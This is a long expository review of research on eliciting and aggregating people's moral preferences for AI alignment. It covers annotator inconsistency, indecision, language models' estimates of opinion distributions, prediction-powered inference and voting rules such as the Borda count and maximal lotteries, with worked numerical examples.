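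Later answers aren't always better, though. The more consistent half of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later sessions deserve more weight, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case the earlier sessions do. The choices would look the same either way. Some existing training methods give recent answers more weight and others treat inconsistency as noise, but a researcher can't choose between them without knowing why the answers changed.

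Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. A researcher could also show participants their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. This would let them correct careless mistakes without undoing a change of mind they endorse, although some might pick whichever answer is easier to defend.

### The same request in different words

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check whether people's answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on a long tradition in survey research, which calls an answer from somebody with no real opinion a non-attitude. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that the answers people gave at different times on several political issues were only weakly correlated.

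One of their tests uses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that, in their judgement, made the same request in different words:

| Request | Average rating of each version | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
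| How to find security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |

For the reactor, the change of wording moved the average by 15 points, so a survey with only one version would give a shifted estimate. For the app, the average hardly moved, but almost as many people gave very different ratings as for the reactor. A researcher who compared only the app's averages would miss that some of the variation in individual ratings doesn't reflect lasting disagreement.

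The cause of that variation is uncertain. Nobody in PluriHarms rated exactly the same prompt twice, so some people's ratings might have varied just as much if the wording had been identical. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. A better design would give people several wordings at random and repeat some of them exactly, so that researchers could estimate the effect of each wording separately from the noise.

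Even this wouldn't detect a person who consistently understands a question differently from everyone else. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can give stable answers, and what may be only a difference in how they use the word will appear in the model as a difference in values. Interviewing people about how they understand the question is a better way to detect this.

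Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PRISM, the chatbot dataset by Kirk and colleagues. They report that the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart for 56% of similar items. This figure is hard to interpret because 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in their main count, but 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) were inconsistent in a robustness check with the same thresholds. Also, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and people may have good reason to score different responses differently.

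In the 44 clearest cases, someone rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. But 18 of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks or similar, and the researchers classed only four as involving values. The cases are therefore little evidence of how stable moral preferences are, though they are good evidence that people will rate things they have no opinion about.

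### A few bad annotators?

If a small group of careless people caused most of the inconsistency, researchers could simply remove them. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and each theme in PluriHarms, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of the same number of their ratings drawn at random

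Suppose someone's ratings of privacy prompts have a variance of 200, and random sets of their ratings have an average variance of 800. The ratio is 0.25, so this person rates privacy prompts much more consistently than prompts in general. A ratio near 1 means that ratings within a theme vary about as much as ratings in a random set.

Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, and the averages were spread continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. Age, education, politics and other personal characteristics predicted almost none of the variation. In a statistical model of 2,216 ratios from 97 people, about 51% of the remaining variance was between themes and only 11% between annotators. Removing the least consistent people would therefore leave most of the instability, so checking which themes produce unstable answers looks more useful.

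The ratio doesn't account for how much prompts on one theme can differ in harmfulness. An annotator who rates every prompt about weapons 100 gets a perfect ratio of zero, while one who rates a question about the history of gunpowder differently from a request for bomb-making instructions gets a higher ratio, although their judgement is arguably better.

The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues simulated majority votes by five annotators, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They interpret the lower ratings as a bias towards permissiveness among inconsistent annotators. The ratio itself might also be partly responsible, because people who rate everything on a sensitive theme as very harmful count as consistent. In either case, removing high-ratio annotators shifts the estimated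 distribution towards stricter views. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Priorities that concern the whole rule

A person can have stable, clear views that single comparisons fail to capture. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies priorities that apply to a whole decision rule, such as wanting benefits to go to different groups in fair proportions.

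Their simplest example has two recipients, whom we can call Anna and Ben, and two equally valuable goods. An egalitarian wants each to get one. If a survey asks who should get the first good, the egalitarian's answer depends on who gets the second, which the question doesn't specify. If Ben gets the second, Anna should get the first, and vice versa. Someone who gives both possibilities equal weight has no egalitarian reason to choose either person.

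Now suppose that Anna is the respondent's sister, and that the respondent cares about equality 99 times as much as about family. The egalitarian reasons cancel out, so only the family preference affects the answers. A standard model fits these answers perfectly by putting all the weight on family, and it recommends giving Anna both goods, which is almost the worst possible rule for this respondent. Flanigan and Si prove that when the reasons cancel exactly, no number of such comparisons can reveal how much a person cares about equality.

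When the reasons don't cancel exactly, a model can misread them. Suppose someone wants 60% of the goods to go to Anna and 40% to Ben, and measures unfairness by adding up the squared gaps between these targets and the actual shares:

| Rule | Anna's share | Ben's share | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good each | 50% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Both to Anna | 100% | 0% | 0.32 |
| Both to Ben | 0% | 100% | 0.72 |

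The best rule is to give each person one good. But in each separate question, choosing Anna avoids the worst outcome, so the respondent tends to choose her both times. Under the model, she should again get everything.

In a population estimate, people who want a balanced result would therefore look strongly biased towards one side. This shifts the estimate away from their real preferences, and it may show two opposed camps when most people want nearly the same compromise. These are mathematical results about an idealised respondent, and real people may make different assumptions about the rest of the rule when they answer.

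Repeating the questions doesn't help, because the answers may be consistent. Researchers have to ask about whole rules, for example by describing two policies for allocating kidneys and the share each age group would receive under each. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities first and then using those priorities to interpret their choices, but they haven't yet tested this.

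### Conflict and indecision

Forced choices also don't show how a person reached an answer. Flanigan and Si contrast two choices about a runaway trolley. In one, the trolley will hit either the respondent's mother or 1,000 strangers; in the other, either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. Many people would hesitate over the first because they have strong reasons on both sides, but wouldn't care how the second turned out.

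Their model keeps the reasons for each option separate. If someone gives equal weight to family and to the number of lives, each option in the trolley choice about the mother scores 0.5, so the total is 1 and the difference is 0. For the bag and the sandwich, the total and the difference are both 0. The Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference, so it predicts a 50% chance of either option in both cases.

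Indecision seems to be common in moral surveys. Flanigan and Si analysed transcripts from an earlier study, in which 20 people each talked through three decisions about who should get a kidney. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 of the 20. One participant, choosing between a patient with a child and another who would live ten years longer, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

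To find out what happens when undecided people have to choose, Flanigan and Si simulated individuals who select one of five candidates on the basis of five features. An active-learning algorithm picked the questions and assumed that all answers followed the Bradley-Terry rule. The losses below are shares of the difference in utility between the best and worst choices available:

| How the person chooses when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
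|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Uses the most important feature that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, but the errors in the estimated weights were larger, at 14% to 24% of the maximum possible. These errors matter more to someone who wants to know what people value than to someone who only needs reasonable decisions.

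Each habit would affect a population estimate differently. Tossing a coin adds noise. Relying on the most important feature makes people look more single-minded than they are, so the estimated distribution is too wide. Favouring candidates like oneself shifts each person's estimated weights towards their own characteristics, and could make demographic groups seem to have opposing moral views when they differ only in how they break ties.

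Flanigan and Si then allowed the simulated people to report that they were undecided. With a moderate amount of indecision, the results were:

| Treatment of indecision | Error in weights after 100 questions (maximum 2) | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm learns from "undecided" answers | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| People must choose, and follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly | 0.16 | 1.2% |
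| The algorithm discards "undecided" answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

An "undecided" answer shows that the reasons on each side are nearly balanced or that both are weak, whereas a choice shows only which side is ahead. In the simulations, letting people distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference, so a single "undecided" button may be enough. Ideal forced choices did better only at the highest level of indecision.

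Discarding the undecided answers was the worst option. In a real survey, it would also remove the people who find a question hardest, making the population look more sharply divided than it is.

The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real participants might press the "undecided" button to save effort. A researcher could discourage this by asking everyone who presses it whether they have strong reasons on both sides or no strong reasons, so that pressing it takes no less work than choosing. Including a few dilemmas that nearly everyone finds easy would help identify participants who press it regardless of the dilemma.

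## Can language models estimate the distribution instead?

Repeating questions, linking answers and offering an "undecided" button all make a survey longer, and people tire after too many questions. A language model can answer thousands for very little money, including questions that no pollster has asked. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models' judgements with people's on 1,618 moral dilemmas, in an experiment that cost 556 dollars. If a model could predict how people's answers divide, a developer could skip most of the survey.

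### Getting percentages out of a model

Researchers have several ways to get an answer distribution from a language model:

| Method | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Asks the same question many times and counts the answers |
| Token probabilities | Reads off the probability that the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on as the next token (a word or part of a word) |
| Demographic personas | Tells the model to answer as, for example, a 60-year-old woman with a degree, then repeats this with other profiles |
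| Direct request | Asks what percentage of people would give each answer, or what the mean and standard deviation would be |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on survey results, so that its token probabilities move towards the real percentages |

Repeated sampling and token probabilities treat the randomness in a model's output as if it were disagreement between people, but there is no reason the two should match. If 60% of people approve of an action, a model may call it acceptable every time because that is the most likely answer. Similarly, a pollster who knows the country is split 60–40 will still give the same personal opinion each time someone asks.

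### Measuring the error

Suppose 40% of people oppose a policy, 20% are neutral and 40% support it. Two models each misplace a fifth of the population:

| | Oppose | Neutral | Support | Total variation | Earth mover's distance | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 20% | 40% | | | |
| Model A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

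Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences. For model A, that is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.2, so 20% of the predicted answers are assigned to the wrong option. With two options, total variation equals the gap between the real and predicted percentages for either option.

Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, accounts for how far the answers are from where they should be. Model B misplaces opponents as supporters, two steps away, so its error is twice as large as model A's. This measure makes sense only if the options have an order.

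The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their average. With base-2 logarithms, 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The distance ignores the order of the options. Model B scores slightly better on it here, so the choice of measure can determine which model looks better.

### Where people disagree

Russo and colleagues' dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, along with replies that each gave a verdict and a reason. Language models train on large amounts of Reddit text, so a model might reproduce a verdict from its training data. To reduce this risk, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post as a neutral story, then asked it three times whether the story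 still looked like a post from the forum. They kept the 7.2% of stories that it never identified as forum posts, with about 32 human judgements each. This filter can't show whether the other models were trained on the original posts. For the published version, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) also checked that the rewriting preserved the meaning, by asking one group of people about the original stories and another about the new ones.

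Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. On average, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 23 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 and by 34 for DBRX Instruct. GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen 1.5 72B fell in between. Giving the models personas with a realistic mix of ages and genders didn't reduce the gap. Pooling the ten models' answers gave a gap of 22 points, slightly smaller than o1's.

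These errors are large. The dilemmas are spread uniformly from near-even splits to near-unanimity, so guessing 50% for every dilemma would have been wrong by only about 25 points on average. The models did well when people mostly agreed, but in the most divided dilemmas the gap was about 30 points for the pooled models and 34 for the GPT models. A model that always gives the majority's verdict would show a similar pattern, because it is wrong by 5 points when people split 95 to 5 and by 45 points when they split 55 to 45.

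The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues used software to extract the values mentioned in each explanation, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine values were in both lists, but the models mentioned the popular ones far more often. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the values models mentioned, compared with 5.5% for people.

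Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found that models' answers were similarly concentrated in choices between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Across the 14 choices, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. The researchers put each question 60 times to each of eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The share of minority answers ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

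The models also differed from people in how they weighed the patients' features. Most people put age ahead of drinking habits but made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, the models rarely used it, though people often did.

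Dickerson and colleagues argue that repeated sampling is the right test for a system that many people will consult, since it shows what advice they would get. But repeated sampling doesn't show what the model would predict if asked how people's opinions divide.

### Asking for the percentages

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) separated these two abilities with a test. They told a model the probability that a biased coin would land on heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities were far from the probability it had been given. When the model wrote out the distribution, or a sequence of 30 flips, the results were much closer.

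The same thing happened with surveys on politics, on cultural values in different countries and on which books people would like to read. The table shows the average total variation between the models' estimates and the real answers of particular groups, such as American Democrats:

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
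| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same percentage, which would have scored 0.363. Stated percentages were the most accurate for every model. Part of their advantage over sequences comes from sampling error, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the three surveys was specifically about moral judgement.

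In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on moral questions. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, rated scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The researchers used 144 scenarios, half of them newly written, and four models: GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-32B. They compared asking for an answer 500 times per scenario with asking directly for the percentage of people at each point on the scale, or for the mean and standard deviation.

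Asking directly generally gave distributions closer to the human ones, but the best format depended on the model. GPT-5 did best with percentages, either alone or averaged with the distribution implied by its stated mean and standard deviation. GPT-3.5 did poorly with percentages and best with a mean and standard deviation. Qwen3-32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

Dillion and colleagues turned a mean and standard deviation into a distribution by drawing from a normal curve cut off at the ends of the scale. As in a hierarchical model, a normal curve can't represent two opposed camps. They also tried a longer prompt that let the language models describe two peaks, but it wasn't consistently better.

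The models' stated standard deviations contained some information about which scenarios divide people. Their correlation with the real ones was 0.32 for GPT-3.5, 0.35 for GPT-4o mini and 0.53 for GPT-5. GPT-5's estimates therefore account for about 28% (0.53 squared) of the variation in disagreement between scenarios. That could help a researcher choose which questions to put to people, but it is too weak to reliably show how divided people are on any one question.

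### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Instead of asking a model for percentages, Russo and colleagues tried to make its repeated answers vary as people's do. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives the model a different set of values each time:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's explanations across the whole dataset. Call the resulting list of shares G₀.
2. For each topic, fit a list of shares G(t) ~ Dirichlet(α × G₀), with α set to 10.
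3. For a dilemma on that topic with N human judgements, draw N value profiles from G(t). A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Put each profile into a prompt and ask the model to judge the dilemma by those values.
5. Compare the share of "acceptable" answers with the human share.

The Dirichlet distribution in the second step lets topics differ from the overall average. Its draws have mean G₀, and a larger α keeps them closer to G₀. If autonomy's share in G₀ is 5.5%, the standard deviation of its share across draws is √(0.055 × 0.945 / (α + 1)), which is about 7 percentage points when α is 10 and less than 1 point when α is 1,000.

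The average gap between the models and people fell from 22 points to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. In the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The share of the ten most common values dropped from 81.6% to 51.3%. When the researchers replaced the 60 values with the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, the method did no better than pooling the models, so the detail of the value profiles seems to matter.

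An 8-point gap would be close to perfect, because with 32 judgements per dilemma, two random samples of people from the same population would also differ by about 8 points on average. If the population were evenly divided, the samples would differ by about 10 points, so the reported 5-point gap is smaller than two groups of people would normally produce. An independent replication would therefore be particularly worthwhile.

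The value profiles also come from the explanations people gave for these same dilemmas. The result therefore shows that a model given plenty of human reasons can combine them into realistic verdicts. A researcher studying a new topic, or a population that doesn't post on Reddit, would first have to collect explanations from people.

### Building a population from demographic groups

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) uses only public population statistics. For each question and country, a model selects relevant characteristics, such as religion or education, in addition to age and gender. The software lists every combination of these characteristics, and the model removes those it labels implausible. For each remaining group, the model writes a persona and then several perspectives that its members might hold. A second model reads each perspective and answers the survey question,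 and the researchers average its token probabilities within each group and then across groups.

They tested the method on 2,088 questions from international surveys in 131 countries, with four small models: Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. The Jensen-Shannon distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses one specially trained model per community, depending on the model and the set of questions. On the full set, the distance was still 0.27 to 0.29. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms) would mean estimating that about 80% of them chose the same answer.

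Writing several perspectives per group helped most on the full set of questions. Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with the answers of real respondents who had the same characteristics. With Qwen2.5-7B, the distance for these subgroups was 0.267 with several perspectives per group and 0.381 with only one, so a single perspective had missed much of the disagreement within groups. Even with several perspectives, the subgroup estimates were less accurate than those for whole countries, where the distance was 0.211.

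Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated share of the population. This looks statistically odd, because post-stratification uses population shares to get the right total when each group's estimate is correct. Here the estimates tended to be worse for the larger groups, so equal weights reduced the influence of the worst errors. The shares were also rough, because the researchers multiplied separate statistics together. If 20% of a country's people are over 65 and 30% have a degree, this method puts older graduates at 6% of the population, even if the real figure is 3%. Equal weighting may stop working if the errors change, so this result is no reason to abandon population weights.

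### Training on survey results

In fine-tuning, the researcher adjusts a model until its token probabilities match the percentages from past surveys. The training minimises the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ (human share of an answer) × log(model's probability of that answer)

This is lowest when the two distributions are the same. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used it to train Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 70% of a set of 1,506 American survey questions. The trained model's average Wasserstein distance was 0.13 on questions it had not trained on, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole set.

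More than half of that gain may have little to do with people's opinions. The original model was overconfident, and Jo also tried correcting this by changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how spread out all the model's answers are. That reduced the distance to 0.17.

Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. Training on nearly any topic improved the results on every other topic, with the largest gains between related ones, such as from politics to trust in institutions. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely topics are related. We would also expect the general improvement if the model had mostly learned to spread its answers out. Comparing the trained model with a temperature-adjusted one on each topic would help separate the two explanations.

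Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. After training on the survey questions, Jo's model did worse on a test of general knowledge. Another version, trained on answers from a television quiz show, often told jokes without a punchline. Wu and colleagues tested an existing fine-tuning method on new questions. It got the best result of any method with Mistral 7B (a distance of 0.217) but the worst with Qwen2.5-7B (0.539, compared with 0.394 without training).

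For moral choices, Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 30 kidney decisions from each of 132 people and had them predict ten more decisions from the same people. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, the best of the four, rose from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a simple statistical model trained only on these decisions, reached 78%. What the language model had learned from its training text therefore gave it no advantage once the human data were available. When the training data included choices to flip a coin, the models learned to make that choice, but mostly in cases where the person had made a decision.

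### Known surveys and unknown ones

All these studies compare a model's output with answers that people have already given, so they support the claim that a model can predict the results of a known survey. A developer who wants to save money by using a model instead of a survey needs evidence that the model can predict answers nobody has collected.

A model may do well on a known survey because its training data included the results or articles about them. Dillion and colleagues tested for this with their newly written scenarios. The correlation between the models' ratings and the human averages was 0.97 to 0.98 for the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones, and the average error was not significantly larger for the new ones. This is good evidence against pure memorisation. However, the test used average ratings of scenarios that range from clearly good to clearly bad, and a model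 can put these averages in roughly the right order without predicting how ratings of any one scenario vary between people.

They also used a survey about family and gender roles in 32 countries. Its results came out after GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B had finished training. The correlation with countries' average answers was lower, at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama. The models could still have learned from the survey's four earlier editions.

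A model's stated confidence may not show when its prediction is wrong. GPT-5's stated confidence in its moral ratings had almost no relation to their error, and GPT-4o mini tended to be further from the human average when it reported more confidence. The models were better at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing. GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of confusion, so it could help researchers find badly written questions before a survey starts.

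One way to judge a prediction is by the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. If opinion is evenly divided and a model's percentages are typically wrong by 15 points, the model does about as well as a sample of 11 people, whose standard error is √(0.25 / 11), or about 15 points. By a similar calculation, Russo and colleagues' ten pooled models were about as accurate on each dilemma as two or three random forum members. Cheap estimates can still be useful when there are thousands of questions and asking even three people about each is too expensive.

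Percentages for separate questions, like unlinked survey answers, don't show which answers come from the same people. Personas produce linked answers, but these are only loosely related to real people's. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the age, sex, education, religion and other details of 16,000 survey participants, and the correlation between the model's answers and the participants' was 0.28.

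The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5, from August 2025, and most of the others are older or much smaller. Later models may predict opinion better, but confirming this would require testing them on surveys conducted after their training. Wu and colleagues say their estimates should not replace surveys or consulting the people affected, especially for decisions about policy or health.

### Correcting the predictions with a small human sample

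A researcher can combine many cheap predictions with a few real answers through a method called prediction-powered inference. It uses the real answers to measure how wrong the predictions are on average, then subtracts that error:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) for the people asked

Suppose a researcher has the demographic profiles of 100,000 people who represent a population, and a model predicts how likely each of them is to approve of an action. The predictions average 62%. The researcher then asks 400 of these people, chosen at random, whether they approve. In this group, the predictions average 61%, but 52% approve. The predictions are therefore 9 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate for the population is 62 − 9 = 53%.

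If the researcher had mixed the 400 real answers with 100,000 simulated ones, the result would have been 62%, about 9 points too high, despite an apparent standard error of less than 0.2 points. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because any consistent error shows up in the 400 comparisons and cancels out.

The model's quality determines how much the predictions add. If the correlation between predictions and real answers is r, and the researcher scales the predictions as well as possible, the variance is about 1 − r² times what the 400 answers alone would give:

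| Correlation between predictions and answers | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no use of the model) | 2.5 points | 400 |
| 0.28 | 2.4 points | 434 |
| 0.80 | 1.5 points | 1,111 |

With a correlation of 0.28, as in Dillion and colleagues' persona test, 100,000 predictions improve the estimate as much as 34 extra respondents would. The gain might be even smaller for a single question, since part of that correlation comes from differences between questions. The predictions help only if the model can tell apart people who answer differently, so a model that gives everyone the same prediction adds nothing, even if it predicts the national percentage perfectly.

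The same formula works for any average, including the share of people who choose the younger patient in both of two different questions. The researcher can therefore use it to estimate how much people disagree, if the 400 people answer both questions. However, a correction from one question doesn't carry over to another. A model that overestimates approval of lying by 9 points could have a very different error on euthanasia.

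The method needs a random sample, since unrepresentative volunteers would bias the correction too. It also needs answers that the model wasn't trained on. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on the 400 answers and then uses the same answers to measure its error, the error will look too small. The same thing happens if the model's original training data already included those people's answers.

Stereotyping is harder to correct, because the average error can conceal different errors in different groups. Suppose the model overestimates approval by 6 points among the 90% of people who belong to a country's majority religion, and by 36 points among the other 10%, because it attributes the majority's opinions to the minority. The overall error is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 36 = 9 points, and subtracting 9 points from the overall estimate corrects it. But subtracting 9 points from each group's estimate leaves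 the minority's estimate 27 points too high.

The researcher could correct each group separately, but a random sample of 400 contains only about 40 members of the minority, so the estimate for that group would have a standard error of up to 8 points. The error would be larger for smaller groups, such as older women in that minority. Some of these groups may not appear in a simulated population. Wu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out implausible combinations can remove minorities that exist. A correction can't restore a missing group unless the researcher knows to look for it and surveys its members.

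## How should an estimated distribution be turned into a decision?

A researcher who knew exactly how moral preferences are distributed would still need a rule for turning them into a decision, and different rules can give different decisions. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people who rank three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. The colours could stand for three policies on allocating kidneys.

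If the five people vote on every pair, red beats green by 5 to 0, blue beats red by 3 to 2, and blue beats green by 3 to 2. Red therefore collects 7 votes in total, blue 6 and green 2. Four aggregation rules give three different results:

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Picks the option that more than half of the people rank first | Blue |
| Borda count | Picks the option with the most votes across all pairs | Red |
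| Random dictatorship | Follows the preferences of one person chosen at random | Blue 60%, red 40% |
| Maximal lottery | Picks the option that beats every other one in a majority vote, and draws lots if there is none | Blue |

Three of the five people rank blue first, which is a reason to choose it. But the other two rank it last, while nobody ranks red last. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so any rule we choose will violate at least one of them.

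### Why reward models count wins

Developers who train a reward model in the standard way are using the Borda count, even if they don't intend to. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks options by Borda count if the comparison pairs are chosen uniformly at random and the data are unlimited.

Training adjusts the rewards until each option's predicted wins match its actual wins:

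Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ (share of people who prefer a to b)

Both sums run over all the other options b, r is the reward, and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The left side increases with r(a), so the option with the most wins gets the highest reward. For the five people, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. These rewards imply that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although only 40% do. With one number per colour, the model can't match all three votes, and red's 5–0 win over green raises red's reward above blue's.

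Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They simulated 2,048 comparisons by this population and trained the model to name a favourite colour. After standard RLHF, it almost always answered red. When they removed green from the options, it almost always answered blue, though nobody's view of red and blue had changed. Standard RLHF therefore violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

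The result also depends on how often people see each pair. In this example, the reward model puts blue first if more than half of the comparisons are between red and blue. Suppose a developer draws the two options in each pair independently from a model that produces red and blue equally often. Red then gets the highest reward if green, which nobody ranks first, makes up more than 20% of the draws, and blue does if green makes up less.

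Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who prefer blue falsely claimed to prefer green to red, red's total would fall to 4, green's would rise to 5, and blue would win with 6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and average utility rank options identically if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. The rankings can differ when a few people care far more about one option than others do. This is because each person in effect contributes an option's percentile among all the options instead of its utility, so extreme preferences count for less. That hurts the low-income students in the college-admissions example, but in other cases it would stop a few people with extreme views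 from dominating.

In practice, developers usually also penalise the trained model for moving away from the original one. If the original model names the three colours equally often, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to exp(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty:

| Strength of penalty | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| λ = 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
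| Share of people who rank it first | 40% | 60% | 0% |

The variety in the model's answers therefore comes from a training setting and is no measure of how much people disagree.

### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with the maximal lottery, which is defined using a game in which two players each name an option. If one option would beat the other in a vote, the player who named it gains the margin of victory and the other player loses the same amount. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for naming each option that no opponent can beat on average. In the colour example, a player who always names blue wins by one vote against red or green, so the lottery gives blue a probability of 100%.

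The lottery is random only when majority votes don't produce a clear winner. Suppose three people have these preferences:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | Blue | Green |
| Bob | Green | Red | Blue |
| Carla | Blue | Green | Red |

Suppose people prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red, each by 2 to 1. The maximal lottery then picks each colour with probability one third. In an experiment with these preferences, a model trained with standard RLHF always answered green, while one trained with a method based on maximal lotteries named each colour about a third of the time. This method is a form of Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer to those of a competing model. The experiment confirms the theory, but it used artificial preferences, one prompt and three one-word answers, so it is weak evidence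 of how the method would handle moral questions.

Maximal lotteries have attractive formal properties, but they don't protect minorities. If 51% of people prefer one of two policies, the lottery always picks that policy, just as a majority vote would.

### A voting system for self-driving cars

Noothigattu and colleagues built a complete system for turning moral preferences into decisions, using 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. It has four steps:

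1. Collect pairwise comparisons from each voter.
2. Fit a separate model to each voter. It has a weight for each of 23 features, including the number of characters, whether they are crossing legally, and counts of each type of character.
3. Average the weights over all voters to get a single summary model.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, give each outcome a utility with the summary model and choose the highest.

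The third step is for speed, since there is no time to run 1.3 million models when a car's brakes fail. The researchers intend the system only for dilemmas that engineering could not prevent and the law does not settle.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to avoid the choice between voting rules. The summary model is a Thurstone-Mosteller model, so its random terms imply a distribution of rankings. If a system treats these rankings as votes, the option with the highest utility wins or ties under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions.

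But the rules agree because of the averaging in the third step. Suppose the people in the colour example have these utilities:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three people | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Blue wins the Borda count under the summary model, but red wins when the count uses the five people's original rankings. The researchers therefore effectively choose the rule when they decide to average utilities, before any voting takes place.

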